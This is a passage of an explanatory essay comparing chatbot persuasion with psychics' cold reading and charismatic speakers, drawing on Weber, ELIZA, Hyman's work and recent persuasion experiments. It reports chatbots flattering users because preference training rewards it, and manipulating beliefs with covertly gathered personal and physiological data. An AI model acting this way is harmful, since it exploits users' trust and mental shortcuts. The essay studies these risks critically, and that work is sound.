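# Charismatic speakers and AI persuasion: what psychics, gurus and demagogues suggest about chatbots

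## Charismatic authority and the comparison with chatbots

Charismatic authority is obedience that people give to someone because they believe that person has extraordinary gifts. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the term its modern meaning, with prophets, war heroes and magicians in mind. Chatbots are conversational programs built on language models. People confide in them, ask them for advice and sometimes change their minds after a conversation, and critics have likened this influence to that of psychics, gurus and demagogues. How far the comparison holds depends on how those human speakers win belief.

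### Weber's account of charisma

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined authority as the probability that a particular group of people will obey commands from a particular source with at least some willingness. Habit, affection and self-interest can all produce obedience, but Weber thought that even together they were too unreliable to sustain a system of authority unless people also believed that whoever gave the commands had a right to give them.

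Weber sorted authority by why people believe it is legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey a set of rules, and they obey an official only within those rules. A tax inspector can demand to see a taxpayer's accounts but has no say in whom the taxpayer marries. Traditional authority belongs to a chief or patriarch whose position is sacred by custom, and custom also limits what he may order. A charismatic leader relies on neither office nor custom. Followers trust the leader personally, and the leader can overturn existing rules. Weber summed up the attitude in the words of Jesus, "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". The disciples join in answer to a call, receive no salaries or promotions, and live on gifts or plunder. Weber meant all three as pure types and warned that real cases seldom match them.

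Weber's definition of charisma does not require the leader's gifts to be real. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic while leaving open that Smith was a sophisticated swindler, because what mattered was how followers regarded him. On this view, charisma exists only while followers recognise it. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a chapter on Weber and his critics, argues further that charismatic authority is a social status that owes more to followers' recognition than to any magnetism in the leader. But Weber wrote that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on the masses' opinion of it; the prophet believes they have a duty to recognise him.

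That recognition starts with a sign, originally a miracle, and the leader has to keep supplying proof. If the leader goes without success for long, and above all if the followers don't benefit from being led, the authority tends to disappear. Weber gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who inherited his charisma but could still lose it. A defeat, a drought or a flood could force him to do public penance or even give up the throne.

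Pure charisma does not last. Weber wrote that it exists only "in the process of originating". Followers come to want families, incomes and some assurance that the movement will outlive its founder, and they turn it into something more ordinary, which Weber called routinization. They may look for a successor by fixed signs, as in the search for a new Dalai Lama, or accept the founder's choice or a relative of the founder. They may also come to believe that a ritual passes the gift on. In the early church, only martyrs and ascetics with a personal gift could absolve grave sins. Later any bishop or priest could, holy or not, because the faithful now trusted the office and the rite. Weber called this the charisma of office. It is probably the part of his theory that applies best to machines, because it describes extraordinary standing that no longer depends on anyone's personal qualities.

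### The psychic, the guru and the demagogue

Weber's examples include rough versions of the psychic, the guru and the demagogue: the shaman who falls into trances, the prophet with his disciples, and Kurt Eisner, an intellectual who led the 1918 revolution in Bavaria. Weber thought Eisner was carried away by his own success as a demagogue. The three types differ mainly in whom they influence and for how long.

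A psychic usually sees one client at a time, for an hour or less, and may never see that client again. Psychics gain influence by appearing to know things that a stranger could not know. Strictly speaking, this is hardly authority, since a psychic gives few orders and Weber expressly excluded influence that comes from, for example, skill in discussion. Charging a fee also departs from the pure type of charismatic authority, in which the leader scorns a regular income.

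Gurus come closer to it. They deal with one pupil or a small circle over years, and their guidance can spread from spiritual practice to money, marriage and which friends the pupil may keep. A demagogue works on a crowd, most of whom will never exchange a word with the speaker, and the listeners take their cue from one another as well as from the platform. (Psychologists have since broken the speaking style of such leaders down into tactics that they can count.)

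A chatbot talks with each user one on one, as a psychic does. But the same program can talk with millions of people at once, and with any one of them for months, so the format alone does not show whether it most resembles a psychic, a guru or a demagogue.

### Persuasion, manipulation and mental shortcuts

Most exchanges between a chatbot and its user involve no command, so "persuasion" is a more useful word here than "authority". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses the word for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes threats. A fitness coach who gets a client to exercise by going through the medical evidence is using rational persuasion.

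Manipulation is persuasion that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide well. If the same coach shames the client about their body, that counts as manipulation even if the coach says nothing false. El-Sayed and colleagues use the coach to show that a single conversation often contains both kinds of persuasion, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

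A mental shortcut, or heuristic, is a quick rule people use instead of working something out. When people judge a message, they often rely on a cue such as confidence. Suppose a tourist asks two passers-by the way to the station. One hesitates, the other points at once, and the tourist takes the second person's directions. That is usually sensible, because people who know the way tend to answer quickly, but it goes wrong when a speaker can sound sure without knowing.

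Philosophers commonly define manipulation as intentional and covert, so chatbots would seem unable to manipulate unless they have intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative *outputs* in terms of a text's likely effect on its reader and the means used, regardless of intent. That seems the right choice for machines whose aims are in dispute, though it relies heavily on experiments to show which effects are likely. Persuasion by fair means can still lead to harm. In one of their examples, sound arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

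### How developers make a chatbot

Developers begin with a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To set the billions of numbers inside the function, developers run it over an enormous collection of writing and repeatedly adjust these numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The trained model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

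Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model that can predict the last line of a proof, or a doctor's reply to a patient, has to capture a good deal about mathematics or medicine. The training text also contains sermons, sales letters, horoscopes and campaign speeches, and a model can pick up the patterns of persuasive speech from these without anyone deciding to teach them.

At this stage the model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of helpful conversations, then on people's preferences. In the basic version of preference training, people read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that the second model gives its replies higher scores. Many developers also reward the chatbot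 for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises.

Preference training makes human approval one influence on what a chatbot writes. People approve of accurate and useful replies, but they sometimes also approve of replies that flatter them. Developers use ordinary readers' opinions to shape a chatbot before its release. In that respect it is more like a psychic who watches the client's face than like Weber's prophet, who claims a gift that does not depend on the crowd's opinion.

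### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

People have been uneasy about talking machines for almost as long as the machines have existed. In the early 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, which most histories count as the first chatbot. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never intended to build a chatbot. He wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation, but the program's fame obscured that purpose. The original code was missing for over fifty years. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, report finding a printout in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT and getting the program to run again.

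ELIZA used a very simple method. It searched each sentence for keywords, took the highest-ranked one, cut the sentence up around it and put the pieces back together inside a stock phrase. Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear but little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only "I am" and, wishing to seem sympathetic, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same template works for anything that follows "I am". "Everybody" outranked "I", so if a user typed that everybody laughed at them, ELIZA could ask whom in particular they were thinking of. If the program found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back something it had stored earlier.

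In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types that men are all alike, and ELIZA prints "In what way". When the user later writes "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA swaps the pronouns and prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". The user goes on to mention a father who is afraid of everybody, and then types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend having made the user come.

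The last reply reads like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967) explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every other response answered only the line just before it, and that any continuity a reader found in the dialogue was an illusion the reader had supplied.

The psychiatric setting made this easy. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist is asking for a reason, not out of ignorance about boats. Weizenbaum argued that users likewise credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves. An odd reply could even raise their opinion of the program, because they would invent a deeper reason for it, but the image collapsed once they had to make too many excuses. The illusion also depended on users' cooperation from the start. Weizenbaum told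 them beforehand to imagine a problem and play the part of a patient, and he noted that the replies deteriorated quickly when someone stepped out of the role.

The best-known anecdote about ELIZA comes from the same 1967 paper. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. The evidence is weak, because someone typing private things in front of her employer might want him to leave whatever she thought of the machine. But she still treated the exchange as private despite knowing that she was talking to a program. This casts some doubt on the hope, expressed at the start of the 1966 paper, that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains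 it in plain language.

Near the end of that paper, Weizenbaum warned that ELIZA shows "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and with it, perhaps, the illusion of a judgement that deserves belief. He saw a danger in this because people were basing more and more important decisions on computer output and, like ELIZA's users, had to decide how far to believe it. His remedy was to display misunderstandings instead of hiding them. When asked for the area of a ball, a later version of the program checked with the user whether to treat the ball as a sphere before calculating. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) went further, warning that any success with language, even in a narrow field and with no theory behind it, would tempt people to believe that the machine had captured something of the essence of man.

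ELIZA is a poor guide to what present chatbots can do. Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not just keep the conversation going. ELIZA discarded nearly everything the user typed and failed the test completely. A current chatbot works from the whole conversation and often passes. Its users therefore face a different problem from the secretary's, because the chatbot is competent but makes errors, and its correct answers and errors are written in the same smooth prose. As in 1966, users still supply part of the illusion themselves.

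### A speaker without a body, a career or a congregation

Writers have since compared chatbots directly with psychics, and American Scientist's *The Manipulative Side of Chatbots and AI* (2025) warns that chatbots can produce the same implicit messages that politicians and marketers use to manipulate listeners. But human persuaders rely on having a body, a reputation of their own to build and followers who meet. Which of their mechanisms still work for a chatbot, which has none of these?

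Lacking a body may be the least important difference between a chatbot and a charismatic speaker. Weizenbaum noted in 1967 that typed conversation loses the gestures, intonations and pauses that help people understand one another, but his users supplied what was missing themselves. Voice modes now restore some of the intonation and pauses.

The comparison is less clear for reputation, because a prophet risks his own with each prophecy, while a chatbot's errors put its company's at risk. Users may trust a chatbot because they already trust the company, or computers generally, which would be closer to Weber's charisma of office than to personal charisma. Useful answers could also persuade users in the way that a prophet's signs persuade followers. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheet every day for a month has regular evidence of its ability, and may then believe what it says about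 their marriage, even though they have no evidence that it is reliable on that subject.

A chatbot user has no congregation to cheer the speaker on or shun the user for leaving, but also has no one nearby to show doubt. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for treating conversational AI as a new kind of risk, all related to this private setting: the system can adjust its approach as the user replies, a long series of exchanges can move a person in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for humans to review.

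## How psychics seem to know a stranger, and whether chatbots do the same

Psychics can seem to know a stranger's character and troubles. Their usual method is cold reading, in which the psychic makes general statements and guesses, watches how the client reacts, and bases the rest of the reading on those reactions. If chatbots do something similar, that might explain why some users feel that a chatbot knows them, and perhaps why it seems intelligent at all.

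### The steps of a cold reading

In *Cold Reading* (1977), the psychologist Ray Hyman explained the method step by step. He had read palms for money as a teenager and later taught the technique to students so they could see how well it works.

The client's decision to come already helps the psychic reader. Hyman wrote that, apart from the curious and the troublemakers, people visit a reader because they need someone to listen to a problem with love, money or health. People are also more alike than they think, and most of their troubles come from the same few major changes, such as starting work, marrying, having children and growing old. Some readers find out more in advance by looking the client up in directories or having an assistant search the coat and purse left outside. Hyman thought that most readers didn't need to do this.

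Next, a good reader acts modestly, so that the client doesn't treat the session as a contest, and explains that success depends on the client's sincere cooperation. The reader adds that the words of a reading may not convey the exact meaning, so the client must relate them to their own life. Hyman considered this the most important advice in the paper. It gives the reader an excuse if the reading fails, and it prompts the client to search their memory for something that fits. Cards or the lines of a palm add some ceremony and give the reader time to think.

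The reader opens with generalities while studying the client's clothes, hands and speech. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a woman who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes made for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon, and he told her to go ahead. (The story has probably improved in the telling.)

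To find the client's problem, the psychic mentions one kind of trouble after another and watches the client's eyes, posture and even pupil size. A palm reader can also say that time is short and ask whether to begin with the heart line, for love, or the fate line, for work and money, because the client's choice suggests which subject the problem concerns.

The reader then uses a technique Hyman called fishing, phrasing a guess as a question and, if the client confirms it, repeating it as fact. Clients often add details of their own and later forget where the details came from. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for three quarters of the time. Afterwards she insisted she had not said a word and praised the reader for telling her things she had just told the reader.

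Wrong guesses do surprisingly little harm to a psychic's credibility. Clients remember the parts of a reading that they matched to events in their own lives and forget the vague or mistaken parts. Even a wrong guess that the client remembers may not matter. A fortune-teller promised twins to one of Sigmund Freud's patients. The patient never had children, yet years later she still spoke warmly of the fortune-teller. Freud thought the fortune-teller had told her what she most wanted to hear.

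The invented reading below combines these steps. The client is a woman of about sixty wearing a man's watch that is too big for her wrist.

| What the reader says | Technique |
|---|---|
| "I only get impressions. You may recognise things that I can't put a name to." | Sets the stage and makes the client responsible for finding the meaning |
| "You're generous with people, but you've learned not to tell them everything." | General statement that fits almost anyone, with some flattery |
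| "I see money, health and a person on your mind. Where shall we start?" | Gets the client to reveal the subject; she chooses the person |
| "Is there a man, maybe someone you've lost?" | Fishing, with a guess based on the watch; she says that her brother died in the spring |
| "Yes, your brother. I felt that loss when you came in." | Feeds her own answer back as something the reader already knew |
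| "There's some paperwork that isn't settled." | Guess from statistics, since most deaths leave paperwork |
| "And June matters. No? Remember it, it may mean something later." | Turns a miss into a task for the client, who will probably forget it |
| "He knows that you did what you could." | Tells her what she hopes to hear |

That evening she may well tell her daughter that the reader knew about her brother.

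### Forer's experiment and what strengthens the effect

The second line of that reading is a Barnum statement, a description that fits almost everyone but that people accept as specific to themselves. The name comes from the showman P. T. Barnum. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same sketch, which he had taken mostly from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. Each student believed it was a personal sketch based on a personality test. Among other things, they read that they had a good deal of unused capacity, tended to criticise themselves, and seemed disciplined but worried inwardly.

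Forer asked the students to score the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Hyman reports that the average score from 39 students was 4.26. Sixteen gave it a 5, and only five gave it less than 4. Students who rated the same sketch almost thirty years later gave it nearly the same scores.

Most of the statements probably were true of the students, so high marks alone don't prove that they were gullible. Their mistake was to think that the test had described them in particular. In an experiment in the 1950s, Hyman and his students gave everyone the same stock sketch, but told half the group that it came from an astrologer and the other half that it came from a new test, the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both halves found the individual statements equally true. But those who believed in the test rated the sketch as a whole more highly and thought it described them accurately as individuals,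 while the others pointed out that it would fit anyone.

The psychologist C. R. Snyder and his colleagues at the University of Kansas studied what makes people accept such sketches. In one experiment, people rated a sketch at about 3.2 out of 5 when they believed it was generally true of everybody. The average rating for the same sketch rose to 3.76 when they had first given an astrologer the year and month of their birth, and higher still when they had also given the day. From this and similar work, Hyman concluded that a sketch is more convincing if the source seems competent, the method seems plausible, the procedure is elaborate and the client believes the result is personal.

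Flattery makes a reading more convincing, up to a point. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024), drawing on a 1985 review by Dickson and Kelly, links the Barnum effect to people's readiness to accept good news about themselves. Hyman's own recipe for a reading was about three quarters desirable statements that sounded specific and one quarter undesirable ones that sounded general, and the criticisms seemed to make the praise believable.

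People are not much more likely to accept an accurate description of themselves than a stock one. In 1955 Norman Sundberg gave 44 students a standard personality inventory and had two experienced psychologists write a sketch of each student from the results. Each student then chose between that sketch and a fake one, and 26 of the 44 picked the fake. This gives no sign that the students could recognise the descriptions written for them, though 26 is too close to half to show that people prefer fakes.

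Hyman attributed this to a skill that ordinary conversation depends on, not to stupidity. Listeners always have to fill in what a speaker leaves out, and a client does the same when working hard to make sense of a reading. He cited an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people described a serious personal problem to a counsellor and then asked yes-or-no questions. The counsellor was an experimenter who read the answers from a randomly generated list. The typical participant still felt that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

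### Readers who fool themselves

Hyman did not believe in palmistry when he took it up as a young man, but a few years of satisfied customers convinced him. Then a professional mentalist he respected suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Hyman tried this with a few clients, and they received the readings just as well as before.

Hyman used the term "personal validation" for judging a method by whether its clients feel satisfied with it. This can mislead the psychic as easily as the client, because each satisfied client makes the psychic more confident, and a confident psychic satisfies more clients. A psychic can therefore be sincere, and may be more convincing as a result. Hyman thought psychologists came to rely too heavily on their personality tests in much the same way.

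### The argument that chatbots automate the con

Hyman had a machine in mind too. He called ELIZA's DOCTOR script "a primitive cold reader", because of its stock phrases and its habit of handing users' own words back to them. In 2023 the software developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason applied the comparison to modern chatbots in an essay called *The LLMentalist Effect*. He thought that language models had no mechanism for reasoning and that their apparent intelligence arose in the user's mind, in six stages that match those of a psychic's stage act:

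1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics seldom go to see psychics, and the keenest users of chatbots are enthusiasts who already half expect to meet an intelligence.
2. Publicity sets the scene. Warnings that it is "early days", or that models "hallucinate", supply excuses for later mistakes, much as a psychic explains that the spirits are hard to hear.
3. The prompt establishes the context. Many people take the answer and leave, but some begin a conversation, which corresponds to the psychic narrowing down the audience.
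4. The users test themselves. The reply sounds specific to them, though Bjarnason held that it was only a statistically likely response to text like theirs.
5. A loop of subjective validation follows. People judge a statement accurate because it means something to them personally, and every further exchange gives them more to find meaning in.
6. The users come away convinced that the program thinks, and they tell others.

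Bjarnason suspected that preference training made this worse. The workers who compare replies are often poorly paid, rushed and not experts on the subject, so he expected them to prefer replies that sounded accurate. He thought developers had built a mechanical psychic by accident and then believed in it, as Hyman had once believed in palmistry.

A year later, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "Both damning and correct". He added that people who believed in language models had fooled themselves.

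The essay is wrong about why chatbots seem capable. In 2026 language models proved theorems that had been open for decades, and proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step mechanically, accepted several of the proofs. Subjective validation requires a person to match a vague statement to their own hopes and memories, so it cannot explain why a proof checker accepts a proof or why a program written by a chatbot runs. Bjarnason was wrong to assume that a model trained to produce likely text could produce only generic text.

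Most useful chatbot replies are also too specific to be Barnum statements, which would suit the next client just as well. An explanation of why one person's spreadsheet formula returns an error is no use to somebody with a different spreadsheet. But "it sounds as though you've been carrying a lot" suits nearly everyone who writes to a chatbot about a bad week. When people ask about their marriage or their character, they can usually check the answer only against their own sense that it fits. Hyman described this situation, and Bjarnason's idea may still apply there.

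### Whether people believe what AI tells them about themselves

The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and then play a simulated investment game. Each person read made-up predictions about their future as an investor, presented as coming from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the other half received unfavourable ones.

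*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) analyses how people react to good and bad news in invented AI predictions, and treats their reactions as a case of Forer's effect. In its statistical model, people who got good news rated the validity of the AI's predictions at about 5.1 on a 7-point scale. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Bad news lowered ratings by 1.19 points, whatever the source. So the label "AI" seems to work rather like the name of the Harvard test in Hyman's experiment.

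People who believed the astrological predictions more also tended to believe the AI's more. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about paranormal beliefs also believed the AI more, with an estimated difference of roughly one and a half points on the 7-point scale between the lowest and highest scorers. Neither an analytical thinking style nor familiarity with AI made a clear difference to how valid people found the predictions.

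The correlation with astrology needs some caution because the same people rated all three sources in one sitting, and a tendency among some of them to rate everything generously would produce a correlation. No one in the experiment talked to a chatbot, either. Lee and colleagues showed that people will accept an invented description of themselves from an AI, which is only the first half of a cold reading. They did not test whether a chatbot draws such descriptions out of its users.

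Some people ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines readings that users of Chinese social media get from the chatbot DeepSeek. It attributes the readings' reputation for accuracy partly to general statements that people fit to their own circumstances, and partly to selective posting, since surprisingly accurate readings make better stories. Hyman's clients heard his misses and forgot them, but people on social media may never see the misses at all, and newcomers arrive expecting accuracy.

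A chatbot might make people feel understood because it has worked out what they are like, though tests of this have not been encouraging. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' guesses with people's own answers to a short personality questionnaire. On whether a person tends to find fault with others, the correlation between guesses and answers was 0.17 for one of Meta's Llama models and −0.06 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Few people reveal this trait in ordinary conversation unless asked. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

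### Persuading people without working out what they want

A psychic has to discover what the client cares about. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to test whether a language model does the same when it persuades. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' name for the ability to understand other people in terms of what they believe and want.

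In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for example the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only some of them and starts out preferring a proposal other than the persuader's. Learning two of the missing facts will lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning two others will lead it to choose the third, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. To win reliably, the persuader must find out what the target already knows and values, then reveal only the facts that help.

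Luck won't get a persuader far. Suppose that it reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself. Its chance of winning is

P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts then turn up among the remaining seven. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%. Moore and colleagues used 10% as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two.

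The experiments compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and in the third they used their own values. The persuader sometimes saw the target's knowledge and values on screen and sometimes had to find them out.

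| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

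When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance at persuading it. It still persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, but the difference was statistically reliable only when o3 could see what the target knew and valued.

o3 did this while asking hardly any questions. In the second experiment, where the target's views were hidden, it asked about what the target knew or valued an average of 0.4 times per game and stated more than four facts. It had said too much when playing with the rational program, but people didn't seem to mind. They also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to find this out by asking, which it was bad at. And they often accepted the persuader's proposal when it was as good for them as their first choice, whereas the program stuck with its first choice. In the second experiment, people never ended up with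 a worse choice than the program would have made from the same facts, so o3's success there doesn't mean it fooled them.

This looks rather unlike cold reading, since Hyman's reader mostly watches and listens, while o3 mostly talked. The two are alike in that the other person supplies the information without noticing how much they have given away, as the woman with the tea leaves did. The 94% figure, however, rests on only 18 games. The researchers had to discard more than half the games in the third experiment, mostly because targets had not started with the choice that their stated values implied. The terse program may also have put o3 at a disadvantage that had little to do with understanding minds. This version of o3 dates from April 2025, and the results give no reason to suppose that later models are as bad at asking questions.

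### How much personal data helps a persuader

Hyman advised readers to study opinion polls, because someone who knows a client's age, education and home town can guess many of the client's views. A chatbot can receive the same facts in its instructions. The best-known evidence that this makes it more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025).

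Researchers assigned each of 900 people a side in a debate on a topic such as school uniforms. Each person debated for ten minutes with another participant or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

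GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with human opponents who had no such data. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the six facts, though people often quote it as the gain from personal data alone. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts themselves account for a rise of nearly 50%.

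Even that figure is uncertain. The original article called the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data significant, at P = 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07, so the experiment is compatible with a large gain from personal data and also with none. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared the month after the correction, repeats the misreading. It gives 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and builds personalisation into its own experiment on that basis.

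*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI that had personal data with AI that did not. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers tested three ways of tailoring the models' replies to each person. In the first, they added the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations together with nine demographic and political details about each participant. In the third, a second model used all this information to pick the most promising reply from several drafts.

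Tailoring added 0.43 percentage points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and none of the methods added as much as one point. An average persuasive conversation in these experiments moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for only a small part of the effect. (The number of factual claims that a model made mattered much more.)

The two studies also differ in design. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue and had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each stage, while the models in the British experiments could argue for up to ten turns against opinions that people actually held. One study reports its results in odds and the other in percentage points, which do not convert neatly. But the results don't conflict, because a small gain is well within the wide range of effects that the smaller study could not rule out. On present evidence, basic personal data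 makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive on political questions.

Perhaps tailoring adds little to arguments that already persuade most people. Sundberg's students found a stock description at least as convincing as one written for them. Demographic facts also reveal little about a person, and tailoring might work better if it drew on what a user has told a chatbot over several months.

### Chatbots that remember their users

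A chatbot with a memory resembles a psychic whose assistant has searched the client's coat, because both start the conversation with information about the person, such as their job, a divorce or a sick dog. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this information. In the Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For some participants, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For others, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and for the rest it started fresh each day.

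Participants rated both informed chatbots as considerably more personal than the forgetful one, but felt no closer to them. They were no more willing to accept impossible suggestions from the informed chatbots in a test of over-reliance, and after the first day they were less inclined to take their advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a program that seems to know you before you have got acquainted may come across as presumptuous. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days went by.

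A chatbot's memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves, which would also help a psychic. People revealed more each day in every group, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The overall difference between chatbots with and without memory was small, about 3.3 disclosures against 3.0, and fell just short of statistical significance.

These chatbots were giving advice and had no instructions to win anyone over, so the results don't rule out a stronger effect from a program that uses its memory to persuade. A psychic's research works because the client can't think how a stranger could know such things. Hyman observed that one unexplained fact leads clients to assume that the psychic knows everything. The results suggest that the comparison with chatbots weakens here, because users can usually remember typing the information in.

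The surprise might return if a program used signals people don't know they are giving, as Hyman's reader does when watching a client's pupils. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sensed but Not Told*, with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen, and in some conversations it secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about the sensors, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without.

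These figures are rough because there were so few participants. They are also hard to interpret because the model received either both the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, or neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adjustment in 15% of cases when the model had only the instructions, in 3% when it had only the measurements, and in nearly all cases when it had both. The measurements therefore changed what the model wrote, but Wei and colleagues did not check whether it had inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Hyman found when he reversed his palm readings that a reader can be convincing without being correct.

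## Fluency, speed, confidence and obscurity as signs of knowledge

Clients responded as well to Hyman's reversed palm readings as to his usual ones, so his delivery probably helped persuade them. People judge most speakers partly by how quickly, smoothly and confidently they talk, usually with good reason.

### Why a sure answer is worth something

People who know an answer tend to give it quickly. Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the Course of Answering Questions*, asked students factual questions aloud. The less sure students felt, the longer they took to answer and the more often they said "um" or used a rising intonation. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, played recorded answers to other people, who used the pauses and intonation to judge whether the speaker knew the answer.

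Bayes' rule gives the weight that a listener should put on such a cue:

odds after hearing the answer = odds before × P(sounds sure | knows) ÷ P(sounds sure | doesn't know)

Suppose the tourist asking the way to the station thinks a passer-by is as likely as not to know it. If people who know the way answer at once 80% of the time, and people who don't know do so 20% of the time, a prompt answer is four times as likely from someone who knows. Hearing one raises the chance that the passer-by knows from 50% to 80%. If people who don't know answer at once just as often, the tourist learns nothing from a prompt answer. The cue is useful only if bluffing is difficult or risky. It is neither for a trained actor, and a chatbot can write wrong answers as easily and fluently as right ones.

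Confidence can be a weak sign of knowledge even among honest speakers. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) reported that eyewitnesses' confidence rarely explained more than 5% of the variation in their accuracy. Five per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If half the witnesses were confident and half were right, about 61% of the confident ones would be right, against 39% of the others. The paper's conclusion that a confident witness is no more likely to be right than a hesitant one is therefore slightly too strong. Psychologists have since come to trust confidence more, at least when a witness expresses it at a first, fairly run identification, before anyone can encourage them.

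### The Dr Fox lecture

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested how far a speaker's delivery could make up for a lack of content. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and gave him a false name, Dr Myron L. Fox, and an impressive false biography. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. They coached him to fill an hour with double talk, invented words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, all delivered warmly, and then to answer questions in the same way for half an hour.

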